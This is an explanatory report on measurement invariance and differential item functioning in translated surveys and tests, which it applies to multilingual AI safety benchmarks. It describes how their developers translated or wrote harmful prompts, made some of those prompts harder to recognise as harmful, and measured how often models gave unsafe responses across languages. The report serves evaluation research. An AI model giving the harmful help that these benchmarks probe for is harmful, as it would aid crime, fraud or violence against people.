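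As it stands, the scale passes both of these levels because all its loadings are equal. Researchers could use it to compare the gap between young and old people across the two countries, just as a rise of ten degrees is the same in Celsius and Kelvin. But it fails the scalar level because of the faulty intercept, so they couldn't compare the countries' averages. Some statisticians add a fourth level, strict invariance, which also requires equal amounts of error. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip it because it doesn't directly affect these comparisons.

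Comparing individuals from different groups requires stronger conditions than comparing group averages. In *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, Sočan shows that even if an instrument has scalar invariance, two people from different groups with the same total score may have different expected levels of the construct. For the expected levels to match, the groups must also have the same average and equally reliable scores. An unusually high score is often partly due to luck, so the best estimate of the person's true level is closer to the group average. Suppose the reliability is 0.8 in two countries whose averages are 50 and 60. For someone who scores 70, the best estimate is 66 in the first country and 68 in the second. The difference is small here, but it could matter to a clinic that applies a single cut-off to patients from several countries.

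### Testing one level at a time

The analyst begins with a model that lets every loading and intercept differ between countries. If this model fits the data well in every country, and each item is clearly related to the construct, the instrument passes the configural test. The analyst then forces the loadings to be equal across countries and fits the model again. The fit almost always gets worse, but if the loss is small, the analyst forces the intercepts to be equal too and checks the fit once more.

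Researchers once relied on a chi-square test to check whether the loss of fit was larger than chance would explain. In a survey of 50,000 people, however, even trivial differences between countries produce a loss that large. Most researchers now look at the comparative fit index (CFI), which rates how much better the model reproduces the data than a model in which the items are unrelated. A perfect fit scores 1. Under a rule from Cheung and Rensvold (2002), a step passes if the CFI falls by no more than about 0.01. Chen (2007) uses the same limit and adds a second index, the RMSEA, which measures misfit and should rise by no more than 0.015.

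For the invented trust scale, the CFI might be 0.990 before any equality constraints, 0.988 with equal loadings and 0.955 with equal intercepts. The scale would pass the test for equal loadings but fail the one for equal intercepts, so the analyst would look for the item responsible.

These limits are conventions, and a fall in the CFI of 0.009 is not much safer than one of 0.011. The CFI also summarises every item in every country, so in a study of 30 countries, one badly translated item in one country may hardly change it, even though that country's average is wrong. An analyst who cares about each country has to check the items one by one, even when the fall in the CFI is within the limit.

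Large surveys often fail the last step, the test for equal intercepts. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) tested six items on trust in other people and in political institutions, using European Social Survey data from 546,954 respondents in 39 countries. The basic model fitted very well in all 11 rounds, with a CFI of at least 0.99. The chi-square test rejected both equal loadings and equal intercepts. Chen's limits gave some support to equal loadings but none to equal intercepts, so by the usual rule researchers should not rank these countries by trust.

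### When only some items match

In 1989 Barbara Byrne and colleagues proposed partial invariance, a way to make such comparisons even when some items are faulty. The analyst lets the faulty items have different loadings or intercepts in different countries and compares the averages using the items that match. Two matching items are enough. In the invented example, giving the item about promises its own intercept in Country B reduces the estimated difference in trust from 0.2 to zero. Leitgöb and colleagues report that a few studies found partial invariance insufficient, while more recent simulations found that it works under various conditions.

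The method depends on an assumption that the data can't confirm. Three descriptions of the invented countries fit the table of averages equally well:

- People in both countries are equally trusting, and the intercept of the item about promises is 0.8 too low in Country B.
- People in Country B are less trusting by 0.8, and the intercepts of the other three items are 0.8 too high there.
- People in Country B are less trusting by 0.2. Three intercepts are 0.2 too high there, and the fourth is 0.6 too low.

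A partial invariance analysis favors the first description because it needs only one exception. That is usually sensible, since one translation mistake is more likely than three identical ones. But suppose the first three items share a set of answer labels, and the translator made "agree" sound weaker in that set. All three ratings would then be too high for the same reason, so the second description would be true. Someone who read both versions could discover this, but an analysis of the answers alone would favor the wrong description.

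Finding the exceptions by hand is slow and somewhat subjective when there are dozens of countries. The alignment method, which Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced in 2014, automates the search. It starts from the model with no equality constraints. It then chooses each country's average and spread so that as many loadings and intercepts as possible roughly agree, leaving a few large exceptions. This doesn't change how well the model fits. As a rule of thumb, the results are trustworthy if fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts are exceptions. Leitgöb and colleagues add that alignment can work even when half are exceptions, because the percentage matters less than whether the true pattern is also the simplest one. If every item differs between countries, alignment will still find a simpler pattern than the true one, and the averages based on it will be wrong.

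Another method suits instruments with many small differences and no large ones. The analyst specifies that the loadings and intercepts are likely to be nearly equal across versions, rather than forcing them to be exactly equal, and this pulls the estimates together. The method works best when the small differences cancel out. If an item has a large fault, the method distorts the estimates by pulling the faulty item towards the sound ones and the sound ones towards it.

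Bratt applied alignment to the two kinds of trust separately. In every round, fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts for trust in people were exceptions, compared with 20% to 41% for political trust. A few exceptions recurred, such as a French item about whether people are fair, but many others changed from round to round, even among the same 12 countries. An exception in one survey is therefore weak evidence of a translation problem, though it is a reason to reread the translation.

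### Differential item functioning

Developers of educational tests ask much the same questions in different terms. Their items have right and wrong answers, so they model the chance of a right answer. Differential item functioning (DIF) means that this chance differs between groups of test-takers with the same ability. In item response theory (IRT), a common model is:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

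P is the chance of a right answer and θ (theta) is the pupil's ability. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a pupil has an even chance of answering correctly. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the item separates stronger pupils from weaker ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Difficulty corresponds to the intercept in the factor model, and discrimination to the loading. Researchers now fit the same kind of model to AI systems, treating each system as a pupil.

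The next table shows how two kinds of translation fault would affect an item whose source version has a = 1 and b = 0.

| Ability (θ) | Source version | Translation that is harder (b = 1) | Translation that discriminates less (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 5% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |

A translation that makes a question harder hurts all pupils, which researchers call uniform differential item functioning (DIF). A translation that makes the question worse at separating weak pupils from strong ones helps the weak pupils and hurts the strong ones. This is non-uniform DIF, and someone who compared only the percentage of right answers might miss it, because the gains and losses can cancel out.

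Test researchers often illustrate DIF with an international study's question about where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live. Swedish pupils found it surprisingly easy because their version used *simfötter*, which literally means "swimming feet" and so suggests the sea. *Simfötter* is the ordinary Swedish word for webbed feet, so the translation was correct, but as with the German *Sechseck*, it changed what the item measured.

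A high percentage of right answers in Sweden would not be enough to show that the webbed-feet item favours Swedish pupils, since they might simply know more about birds. Researchers therefore compare pupils of equal ability. In the Mantel-Haenszel method, they sort pupils into bands by total score, compare the two groups within each band, and combine the results. Suppose that among pupils with 20 right answers out of 30, 80% of the Swedes and 60% of the others get the webbed-feet item right. If other bands show a similar gap, the item favours the Swedes.

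Hambleton reports in *Adapting Achievement Tests into Multiple Languages for International Assessments* that as few as 50 people per group can be enough to reveal a bad translation, because the effect is often large. According to Behr et al., item response theory is harder to use in surveys because it needs many items, and questionnaires often have only a few for each construct.

Matching can also expose differences unrelated to language. Hambleton describes an American mathematics test that researchers adapted for China. Chinese eighth-graders did disproportionately badly on items such as "find the estimate of the product of 98 and 11". The translators hadn't noticed a problem because the Chinese wording was fine, but Chinese schools didn't teach estimation. Whether the items were biased depends on whether the researchers wanted the test to measure estimation. If they did, the low scores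 reflected a real difference in achievement.

### Choosing the anchor items

Matching requires a measure of ability, and often the only one available is the total score on the test itself. Any faulty items make that score faulty too.

Suppose a researcher compares pupils from Country A and Country B who all scored 5 out of 10 on a test. Because their totals are equal, if pupils from Country B did worse on one item, they must have done better on the rest overall. If they trail by 18 percentage points on a single faulty item, they lead by an average of two points on each of the other nine, which distorts the comparison only slightly. But if five items are faulty and they trail by 20 points on each, they must lead by an average of 20 points on the other five. The researcher then sees five items that favour Country A and five that favour Country B, and can't tell from the results which five are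 faulty.

The researcher could match pupils on anchor items alone, meaning items that behave alike in both countries. But identifying those items requires knowing the pupils' ability, which has to be measured with anchor items. Researchers commonly start by matching on the whole test, then drop the items that show DIF, recalculate everyone's score and repeat until the list of dropped items stops changing. This works if the faulty items are few or their effects cancel out. When most of them favour the same country, the first round of matching can be so inaccurate that the researcher drops sound items and keeps faulty ones.

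Experts can also choose the anchors by reading the items. A sum written in digits is a safer choice than a question that depends on an idiom. Experts are still assuming that the anchors work the same way in each version, but they base this on the items' content, not on the scores. Some newer models don't require the researcher to name any anchors, though they typically assume, as alignment does, that most items work the same way across versions.

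### Hebrew and Russian test items

Israel's university entrance test shows how much differential item functioning (DIF) can remain in a professionally translated test. According to cApStAn's *Translatability of test items and challenges in scoring and equating adapted tests*, the test usually counts for half of an applicant's admission criteria and school-leaving exams count for the other half. Its developers write it in Hebrew and produce versions in Russian and several other languages.

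*Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items* (Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci, 1999) compared how Hebrew and Russian speakers did on the verbal items and found differential item functioning (DIF) in 34% of them. The share was 65% for analogies ("A is to B as C is to what?") and 45% for sentences with missing words, so the combined share for the remaining items, on logic and reading comprehension, must have been below 34%.

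Most of the troublesome analogies favoured the Russian speakers, so a translated test does not always disadvantage the people who take it. Hambleton explains that analogies can rarely be adapted successfully, because it is nearly impossible to find words in two languages that have the same meaning and are equally familiar. An analogy also consists of only a few words, so if one of them is rare in Hebrew and common in Russian, the item becomes easier in Russian. In a long passage, readers can often work out a hard word from the context.

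A panel of translators suggested why each item had functioned differently between versions. Allalouf and colleagues grouped the main reasons into changes in word difficulty, item format, cultural relevance and content. Grammar alone can change an item's format. In Turkish, the object of a sentence often comes near the beginning, so a gap at the end of an English sentence moves to the front, and Turkish pupils reach it before they know what the question is about. The translators' explanations are informed guesses, and testing them would require giving revised items to other applicants.

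A team that finds DIF in an item can remove the item, retranslate and retest it, or keep it and give it separate parameters for one country, as PISA's analysts did for Viet Nam. Removing items is the simplest option, but dropping a third of a test could leave it measuring something narrower than its developers intended. The Israeli institute that runs the entrance test also tries to prevent problems by having its translators judge each translated item by itself, for example by checking that it has only one correct answer, before they compare it with the Hebrew.

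### Whether comparison requires invariance

Leitgöb and colleagues hold that researchers can compare averages with confidence only if an instrument has at least partial or approximate scalar invariance. Others think this rule makes researchers discard good data. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that the problem of non-invariance is overstated and that a failed test does not prove that people in different countries understood the items differently.

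Their main argument is that on answer scales with fixed ends, loadings can differ between countries just because the averages do. If nearly everyone in a country chooses 9 or 10 out of 10, the answers vary little, so the items can't rise and fall together as much as they do in a country where answers range from 1 to 10. With a yes-or-no item, the variance of the answers is 0.25 where half the people say yes and below 0.05 where 95% do. Welzel and two of his co-authors later offered a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration of the argument in *Against the Mainstream*.

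They also argue that the tests examine individuals, whereas researchers who rank countries use averages, in which random errors cancel out. They would rather judge a measure by whether it predicts what theory says it should. They also question the factor model, which treats answers as effects of an underlying construct. Bratt gives the alternative example of alcohol consumption, which a researcher can measure by adding up someone's beer, wine and spirits. The total still measures consumption even if people who drink more beer don't drink more wine, so the items don't need to be related.

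In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply that Welzel and his co-authors give too little theoretical justification for treating people's values as a sum of this kind, and don't discuss how much harder this makes it to validate an instrument. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) agree that researchers shouldn't rely on one statistical tool, but the main objection to relying on prediction instead is the title of their paper, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*.

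Welzel and colleagues are right that a failed test doesn't prove that people misunderstood a question, since answers clustered at one end of the scale can produce the same result. But averaging removes only random errors. The word "always" lowers Country B's average by 0.2 whether 500 or 500,000 people answer. Checking whether the scores predict other variables wouldn't reveal the error either. If trust rises with national wealth across 50 countries, a shift of 0.2 in one of them will barely weaken the relationship, even though it puts that country in the wrong place in the ranking. A bad translation also distorts scores made by adding items up instead of modelling them, as would happen if "a glass of wine" became "a bottle of wine".

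The statisticians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke go further and deny that comparing groups requires invariance. When items differ between countries, they argue, a researcher can still average the difference over all the items, and statistics alone can't show that this is worse than setting some items aside. In the invented example, they could defend a difference of 0.2, where partial invariance gives zero. They also object that a researcher using partial invariance can end up comparing Poles with Germans on one set of items and with Austrians on another. And if an item differs because of something that is part of the construct, as estimation might be in mathematics, removing the item makes the test less valid.

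Robitzsch and Lüdtke are right that the data can't show which of the three descriptions of Country B is correct, and that anyone who excludes an item should have a reason beyond the statistics. But some items should still be excluded. Nobody who knew about "always" would want it to lower Country B's score. The team finds the reason for excluding that item by reading the translation, and the test helps them decide which of many items to read first. Robitzsch and Lüdtke also accept invariance tests as a way to screen for problems.

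Bratt compared simple country averages for the trust items in the European Social Survey with the scores from alignment. The two correlated at 0.98 or higher in every round, although the items lacked scalar invariance, so either would be adequate for a descriptive chart of trust in Europe. But the simple averages made the results look more precise than alignment did, and they sometimes showed a different pattern of change within one country. For political trust in Belgium over the years, the correlation was only 0.79. Bratt concludes that researchers can often use simple averages to describe countries but should check them against alignment.

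### What the tests cannot show

A failed test shows that an item works differently across versions but not why, so Behr et al. recommend follow-up questions such as those Meitinger used to find out what people meant by "social security". An instrument can also pass despite a serious fault, because in a small sample the fault may be too hard to distinguish from chance.

More data won't reveal a fault that affects every item equally. Suppose the translator of the trust scale had lowered all four intercepts by 0.2 instead of one by 0.8. The scale average in Country B would still be 3.8, but no item would stand out from the others. The model would fit perfectly, and the whole difference would show up as a difference in trust. Method bias often works this way, for example when people agree with every statement out of politeness.

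Bratt found a real case in the European Social Survey. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the tenth round replaced interviews with self-completed questionnaires. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries and recovered when the interviewers returned, while countries that had kept their interviewers saw no such drop. People had probably given more trusting answers to an interviewer. Scores from the two groups of countries were clearly not comparable in that round, but alignment found fewer exceptions than in the rounds before and after. For political trust, 18% of the loadings and intercepts were exceptions, compared with 27% in the round before and 23% in the round after. Bratt could see the problem only because the survey had covered the same countries before and afterwards and had recorded which of them changed their method.

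The tests also cover only the items in the instrument. Suppose researchers translate a Western questionnaire on filial piety into Chinese, and all its items are about respecting and visiting one's parents. Chinese and American respondents may understand every item identically, and the questionnaire may pass at the scalar level, but it omits the financial support that the Chinese notion includes. The scores would allow a fair comparison of respect and visits but not of filial piety, and researchers could not detect the omission from any statistic calculated from those answers.

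Deleting items with DIF can make this worse. If the team had included an item about money, Chinese and American respondents who were equal on the other items would probably have answered it differently. The test would have flagged the one item that covered the local form of the construct, and a team that automatically removes flagged items would have deleted it. The questionnaire would then have passed more easily than it would have with the item included.

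Researchers have to collect missing content from people in the target culture, as the team in Harare did when it asked patients and healers how they talked about distress. Similarly, the prompts in a translated safety benchmark may work the same way in English and Bengali but omit the harms that matter most in Bangladesh.

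## How multilingual safety benchmarks are made

A team building a multilingual safety benchmark can, like a survey team, translate existing prompts, adapt them, or have new ones written for each country. Six benchmarks published between 2023 and 2026 cover most of the possibilities. None of their developers describes following a survey procedure such as TRAPD, but several carried out parts of one under other names.

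### Translated prompts

The oldest of the six is XSafety, which Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) presented in *All Languages Matter*. It has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, with 200 for each of 14 safety issues such as crime, insults and privacy. Only one of the 14 sets was originally written in English. The other 13 came from a benchmark for Chinese models, so most of the English prompts are translations too.

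The team first removed prompts tied to life in China, such as one about newcomers and crime in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Google Translate then produced a draft in each language, and professional translators from a data annotation company proofread it twice. Their modification rate was 15.5% in the first round and 3.4% in the second. The researchers checked a random 10% of the translations and accepted more than 99% of that sample. The proofreading cost $3,000, or about 12 cents per translated prompt.

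The lower rate in the second round suggests that few language errors remained, but it is little evidence that each prompt still asked for the same harm. Wang and colleagues warned that the translated sentences might not represent harm in other cultures, and they asked the proofreaders to adjust any that didn't. This left what survey researchers call adaptation to people hired to correct a translation. The paper gives a single modification rate for corrections and adaptations together, so readers can't tell whether the proofreaders adapted hundreds of prompts or none.

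The four models tested, all from 2023, gave unsafe responses to an average of 8.0% of the English prompts, 16.7% of the Chinese ones and 33.8% of the Hindi ones. Most of the prompts were originally in Chinese, so the rate could be lower in English than in Chinese because translation softened the prompts. Softening can't easily explain the higher Hindi rate, because the Hindi prompts went through the same process as the English ones.

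The scoring also depended on translation, because Google Translate put the responses into English before ChatGPT judged whether they were safe. People later judged a sample. ChatGPT rated 13.6% of its own Hindi responses and 2.0% of its English ones unsafe, while the human judges rated 9.3% and 2.3% unsafe. The gap between the languages was therefore 11.6 points with ChatGPT as judge and 7.0 with human judges. For LLaMA-2's responses, the two methods gave almost the same gap. The discrepancy for ChatGPT's responses is a method bias, which better translation of the prompts would not have removed.

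Government AI institutes used newly translated prompts in a joint test published in January 2026. They gave two models more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, and had both people and a model judge score the responses. The institutes found that literal translation was not enough, and acknowledged that equivalence is hard to achieve even after someone rewrites a prompt.

### Translation with written instructions

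*IndicSafe* gave its translators much more detailed instructions than a request to proofread. Its source prompts were also closer to the people the benchmark is about. Researchers with regional expertise wrote 500 prompts in English, drawing on South Asian news, online forums and messaging apps. The prompts cover subjects such as caste discrimination, religious hatred and health misinformation, and 125 of them are harmless. Because the prompts already described South Asian situations, the translators did not have to turn American situations into Indian ones. But the prompts were the same in all 12 languages, and one about an Indian state election may mean little to an Urdu speaker in Pakistan.

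Eighteen native speakers translated and reviewed the prompts. If a prompt depended on a very local idiom, legal system or piece of satire, the guidelines called for a more suitable local alternative. Reviewers checked 720 prompts, ranging from 40 each in Nepali and Urdu to 100 in Hindi, and found 28 that needed replacing. If the 5,280 unreviewed prompts are faulty at the same rate, about 205 faulty ones remain in the benchmark. Tamil had the highest rate, with five of 60, but that sample is too small to tell whether the Tamil translation was worse than the others.

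In the paper, all 12 language versions of a prompt received the same safety label in only 12.8% of cases. The label classifies the model's response as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Agreement across all 12 languages is a strict requirement. Even if each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would agree only about one time in eight.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the model judge, GPT-4o. Its instructions put an appropriate refusal under "safe" and a clear refusal under "refusal", so the same kind of response could get either label. They also count factual mistakes as unsafe, so a model can look unsafe in Odia because it got a harmless fact wrong. Human annotators agreed with the judge more in Hindi than in Nepali, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 compared with 0.57 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

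The researchers attribute the differences to the models rather than to translation, although they concede that subtle shifts in meaning may remain. They checked that two standard tools for splitting text into units could process all 12 languages. This makes it unlikely that unreadable text caused the differences, but it can't rule out that translation changed the meaning of some prompts.

### Mixing native and rewritten prompts

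*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines text that people wrote online in each language, translations of English prompts, and translations rewritten to suit the local culture. The benchmark has about 45,000 entries in 12 languages, including Hungarian, Serbian and Malay.

For the rewritten prompts, Google Translate or a language model produced a first draft. A model then listed its errors and rated, from 0 to 1, how well the draft would work as a safety test. If the rating was too low, a model rewrote the prompt. Human reviewers then corrected the results. The model's assessment resembles a TRAPD review, except that it covers only one draft and involves no group discussion.

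The researchers examined samples of 500 entries in Bengali and Malay. With plain translation by a language model, 71% of the Bengali entries and 36% of the Malay entries had errors. The full process reduced these rates to 12% and 3%. The paper doesn't separate errors that changed the harm from those that only sounded awkward, which matter much less for a safety test.

The instructions covered local names, currencies, addresses and idioms. They also allowed the rewritten prompt to be more harmful than the original, but never less. Ning and colleagues wanted to stop translators and models from softening the prompts. But this one-way rule can shift the results, because a more openly harmful prompt may be easier for a model to recognise and refuse. The model could then look safer in the target language than it is.

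To collect native text, the team gathered material from forums and social media and kept what was flagged by two safeguard models, which are AI models that screen text for harmful content. A safeguard model that performs poorly in Serbian may miss harm that Serbian speakers express indirectly, and the benchmark would then exclude that text. The researchers also worked with native speakers to find culturally specific material, which should have filled part of this gap.

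Native text makes the benchmark more realistic but harder to compare across languages, because each language has different items. On an overall scale where lower is safer, GPT-4o scored 18.6 in Thai and 30.5 in Hungarian. Either the model was less safe in Hungarian or the Hungarian items were harder. The researchers gave every entry one of four severity levels, which makes the scores easier to compare, but equally severe requests can still differ in how easy the harm is to spot.

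### Prompts by local writers

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) used three methods to produce *SEA-SafeguardBench*, which covers English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They used it mainly to test safeguard models.

The first part consists of 600 English examples from existing benchmarks. Google Translate produced a draft of each example in each language, and bilingual annotators had to edit every draft. The researchers started from a machine draft because annotators who translated from scratch all produced different versions, while those who edited the same draft and followed the guidelines produced nearly identical ones.

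Tasawong and colleagues saw this as an advantage because it made the translations consistent, but a TRAPD team relies on differences between independent drafts and would see it as a loss. The annotators could also make the wording ruder or more harassing to sound realistic, so the translated prompt could become more openly harmful than the English one, as in LinguaSafe.

For the second part, annotators named 1,338 topics from their own countries, such as festivals, foods, beliefs and taboos. They then wrote pairs of prompts, one safe and one harmful, about the same topic in both English and their own language. This comes close to decentering, because the annotator can adjust either language version. The pairs also make the test fairer, because a safeguard model that judges prompts only by topic, such as the name of a festival, will get one prompt in each pair wrong.

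For the third part, annotators first compiled lists of things people should not do in each country, either writing them or finding them online. Models turned these into requests for content such as articles, and GPT-4o wrote the responses. Professional translators then translated the requests and responses from English. Four annotators labelled each example as safe, sensitive or harmful by the relevant country's standards.

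Annotators disagreed more about cultural content than about generic topics. For example, some rated criticism of the Thai royal family as safe and others rated it as unsafe. Each example received the label chosen by the majority, and examples without a clear majority went into the sensitive category. This keeps disputed cases in the benchmark, but it mixes prompts that most annotators found sensitive with prompts on which they disagreed.

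Safeguard models' average score for classifying prompts was about 36 points out of 100 lower on the third part than on the first, both in English and in the regional languages. Since scores fell as much in English, the cause is probably the content of the prompts rather than their language, a distinction that other researchers have tested with paired prompts. The researchers attribute the drop to a lack of cultural knowledge, but the scores exaggerate the difference. On this measure, a model that ranked prompts at random would score roughly the percentage of prompts that are harmful, which is 58 in the first part and only 22 in the third, so an equally good safeguard would be expected to score lower on the third part.

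The benchmark depends on a narrow group of 50 annotators, all students at leading universities who had passed an English test. Fifteen spoke Thai but only three spoke Filipino, although four annotators supposedly labelled each example. A trial round of ten examples tested the annotators rather than the prompts. Nobody from Brunei, Laos, Cambodia or East Timor met the requirements, so the benchmark leaves those countries out.

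### Local rules and local categories

Developers can also start with what each country forbids. For *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 17 laws, drafts and guidelines on AI from 13 countries. GPT-5 extracted safety rules from each document in its original language, and models then wrote prompts in the same language, some breaking the rules and some respecting them. The benchmark covers 13 language settings, counting Canadian French separately, and contains no translated prompts.

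This method avoids translation errors but measures a different construct. The documents mostly cover how companies and public bodies should develop and use AI. One German category includes CE marking, the label that shows a product meets European requirements. A prompt about selling an AI system without that label tests whether a safeguard model can apply product law, but reveals little about the harms that worry people in Germany. The German, Dutch, Italian and Spanish sets are also all based on the same law, the EU AI Act, so their underlying rules have little to do with national differences.

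The number of risk categories ranges from six in Turkish to 19 in Brazilian Portuguese. Zhao and colleagues kept these differences because they reflect the documents. This helps a company check a safeguard against one country's rules, but it gives little basis for ranking languages by safety.

Five AI models labelled each prompt and response, and the researchers kept only those that at least four models labelled the same way. This makes the labels more consistent, but it may remove cases where local opinion differs from the models' usual view. Automatically deleting items with DIF carries the same risk. SEA-SafeguardBench handles disputed examples better by keeping them and giving them their own label.

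Legal professionals also compared the extracted rules with the documents and found that they matched closely. The researchers then sampled 80 prompts and responses per language, and ten native speakers judged each one. Their judgments agreed with the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time on average. This was the closest any of the six teams came to a pretest with ordinary speakers, but the participants judged whether an example was safe and did not explain what they thought it meant. A participant could therefore misunderstand a request and still give the expected label. Many Mexicans had similarly answered the question about social security while thinking of crime.

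*XL-SafetyBench* has a shared core with local additions, as some survey questionnaires do. It covers ten countries, each with one language and 50 subcategories of harm. Half of the subcategories are the same in every country, such as phone scams and election disinformation, and the other half are specific to each one. One Korean subcategory is fraud involving *jeonse*, a lump-sum housing deposit, which a translated list of American crimes would not include.

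A language model searched the web for local subcategories and proposed candidates, which a second model checked. Two native annotators then rated the seven best candidates in each of five broad categories, and the team kept the five with the highest average rank. The team chose the prompts in a similar way. All 20 annotators had a degree and had lived in the country concerned for at least 15 years, and ten also co-wrote the paper.

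The two annotators for each country nearly always agreed on whether a candidate was valid, but agreed only moderately when rating candidates (kappa of about 0.5). The team averaged their rankings, whereas in a TRAPD review the annotators would have discussed their disagreements. The annotators chose from a model-generated list, which could easily omit a harm that people talk about but rarely describe online.

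The shared half is also less uniform than the core of a survey, because the countries share topics but not items. The models wrote new prompts for each country, referring to local banks, apps and laws. The developers then made the prompts harder to recognise as harmful and kept those that had drawn an unsafe response from one of three other models. This selection may have left some countries with harder prompts than others.

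Ten leading models gave unsafe responses to an average of 57.0% of the prompts for the United Arab Emirates and 34.5% of those for the United States. According to the paper, its design can't separate the effect of language from that of country. Differences in how hard the prompts are could also explain part of the gap.

The scoring scheme handles one kind of method bias well by counting irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from refusals. Of the 27 models tested that were developed for particular countries, seven had an unsafe-response rate below 35%, but four of those seven gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than proper refusals. A benchmark that counted every harmless reply as safe would have given these four models credit for failing to understand the question.

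A second set of prompts tests whether models detect cultural mistakes in everyday requests. In one Turkish example, the user asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. The ten leading models detected 83.2% of such problems in short, direct questions but only 49.9% when the problem was a minor detail in a longer request. The researchers report these results separately from those for refusing harmful requests, which is a different skill.

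### Which survey steps the developers took

The table below records which survey steps each paper describes for its prompts. It mostly leaves out the labelling of responses, where several teams took more care. "Not in main text" marks a step that is missing from the body of a paper with long appendices.

| Benchmark | Independent drafts | Reconciliation | Adjudication | Pretest with the population | Documentation | Comparability test |
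|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSafety | Not reported | Not reported | Spot check of 10% | Not reported | Modification rates | Not reported |
| *IndicSafe* | Not reported | Not reported | Reviewers approved or replaced prompts in a 12% sample | Not reported | Translation guidelines and number of replacements | Not reported |
| LinguaSafe | Not reported | Not reported | Protocol calls for experts to review a sample | Not reported | Protocols and error rates for two languages | Not reported |
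| SEA-SafeguardBench (translated first part) | Only in a preliminary trial | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Annotator guidelines | Not in main text |
| BabelSafe | No translation | No translation | Models voted on labels | Native speakers labelled a sample | Sources, rules and instructions to models | Not in main text |
| *XL-SafetyBench* | No translation | Annotators' rankings averaged | Either annotator could reject a candidate | Not in main text | Annotator instructions and agreement figures | Not in main text |

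The teams that translated prompts generally gave reviewers one version to approve or correct. Reviewers can fix obvious mistakes this way, but they are less likely to question a fluent sentence that asks for something slightly different. Reviewing only a sample lets developers estimate how many prompts are faulty, but it also leaves the faults in the rest of the benchmark.

None of the papers describes asking ordinary speakers how they understood the prompts. The developers mostly relied on translators, students and other educated annotators. A student in Bangkok, for example, may not know how a farmer or a drug dealer would phrase the same request.

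The comparison of safety labels in IndicSafe does not test comparability, because differences in the labels could come from the model's behavior or from changes in the prompt. Separating these causes requires testing the prompts for differential item functioning (DIF).

The teams did best on documentation, as most published their guidelines or procedures. Readers can still disagree about what a team did. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks in 2026, recording how each was produced and scoring it on nine dimensions, but agreement on the scores was modest. XSafety shows how such disagreements can arise. The IndicSafe paper lists it as not translated by humans because it began with machine translation, while Tasawong and colleagues credit it with a human-verified translation. If teams recorded each machine draft, the final wording and the reason for any change, readers could see how much of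 the work people had done.

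## Experiments that separate language from cultural content

Suppose a developer adapts a safety prompt requesting help to defraud an American bank into a Korean prompt about a Korean bank. If a model refuses the first and complies with the second, the developer can't tell whether the model is less careful in Korean or fails to recognise a fraud that depends on Korean banking. XL-SafetyBench has this problem because it pairs each country with its own language.

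Separating the two explanations requires two more versions, one in Korean about the American bank and one in English about the Korean bank. The four versions form a two-by-two design, and the table shows invented unsafe-response rates for each.

| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Korean | 20% | 30% |

The Korean language lowers the rate by ten percentage points and the Korean setting raises it by the same amount, so a developer who compared only the original with the fully adapted version would find 30% in both and wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

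The design also shows whether one change alters the effect of the other, which statisticians call an interaction. If the bottom right figure were 40%, switching the language to Korean would lower the rate in the American setting but make no difference in the Korean one.

### Four versions of the same request

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) used this design for English and Korean in *ROK-FORTRESS*. They work at Scale AI, an American data and evaluation company, and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Their benchmark has 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. They took 739 from FORTRESS, an English benchmark, and wrote the other 496. Each task pairs a harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic.

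Only 670 of the tasks have all four versions. The other 565 mention no particular country, so they have just an English and a Korean version. Native Korean speakers translated the tasks and were not allowed to use AI tools. For the 670 tasks, they also replaced American people, places and institutions with comparable Korean ones. For example, the Groom Lake test site became the Anheung test site. They then translated the result back into English, and reviewers checked whether the prompt's intent had changed.

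Each task comes with its own list of yes-or-no criteria, usually about six, for harmful content in the response. A criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3 depending on how dangerous the information is. Naming a dangerous substance might count 1, for instance, and explaining how to make a weapon from it 3. The score for one response is:

score = 100 × (total weight of the criteria it meets) ÷ (total weight of all the criteria)

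A refusal scores zero, and a model's harm score is its average over all tasks. If a task has criteria with weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1, and a response meets the criterion with weight 1 and one of those with weight 2, it scores 100 × 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5. The harm score therefore reflects how much harmful help a model gives, whereas an unsafe-response rate only measures how often it gives any.

### Lower harm scores in Korean

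The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and four Korean models. Harm scores ranged from 6 to 51. On average, switching from English to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points, and switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4.

| Change | What stayed the same | Models whose harm score fell |
|---|---|---|
| English to Korean | No country mentioned | 12 of 14 |
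| English to Korean | American setting | 13 of 14 |
| English to Korean | Korean setting | 12 of 14 |
| American to Korean setting | English | 14 of 14 |
| American to Korean setting | Korean | 11 of 14 |

Lee and colleagues calculated the average language effect from the 565 tasks that mention no country and the average setting effect from the other 670, so the exact ratio between the two deserves little weight. The last four rows of the table show that both effects also appear within the tasks that have all four versions.

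The researchers found no reliable interaction for most models. But for two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the drop from English to Korean was 7 to 8 points smaller in the Korean setting than in the American one.

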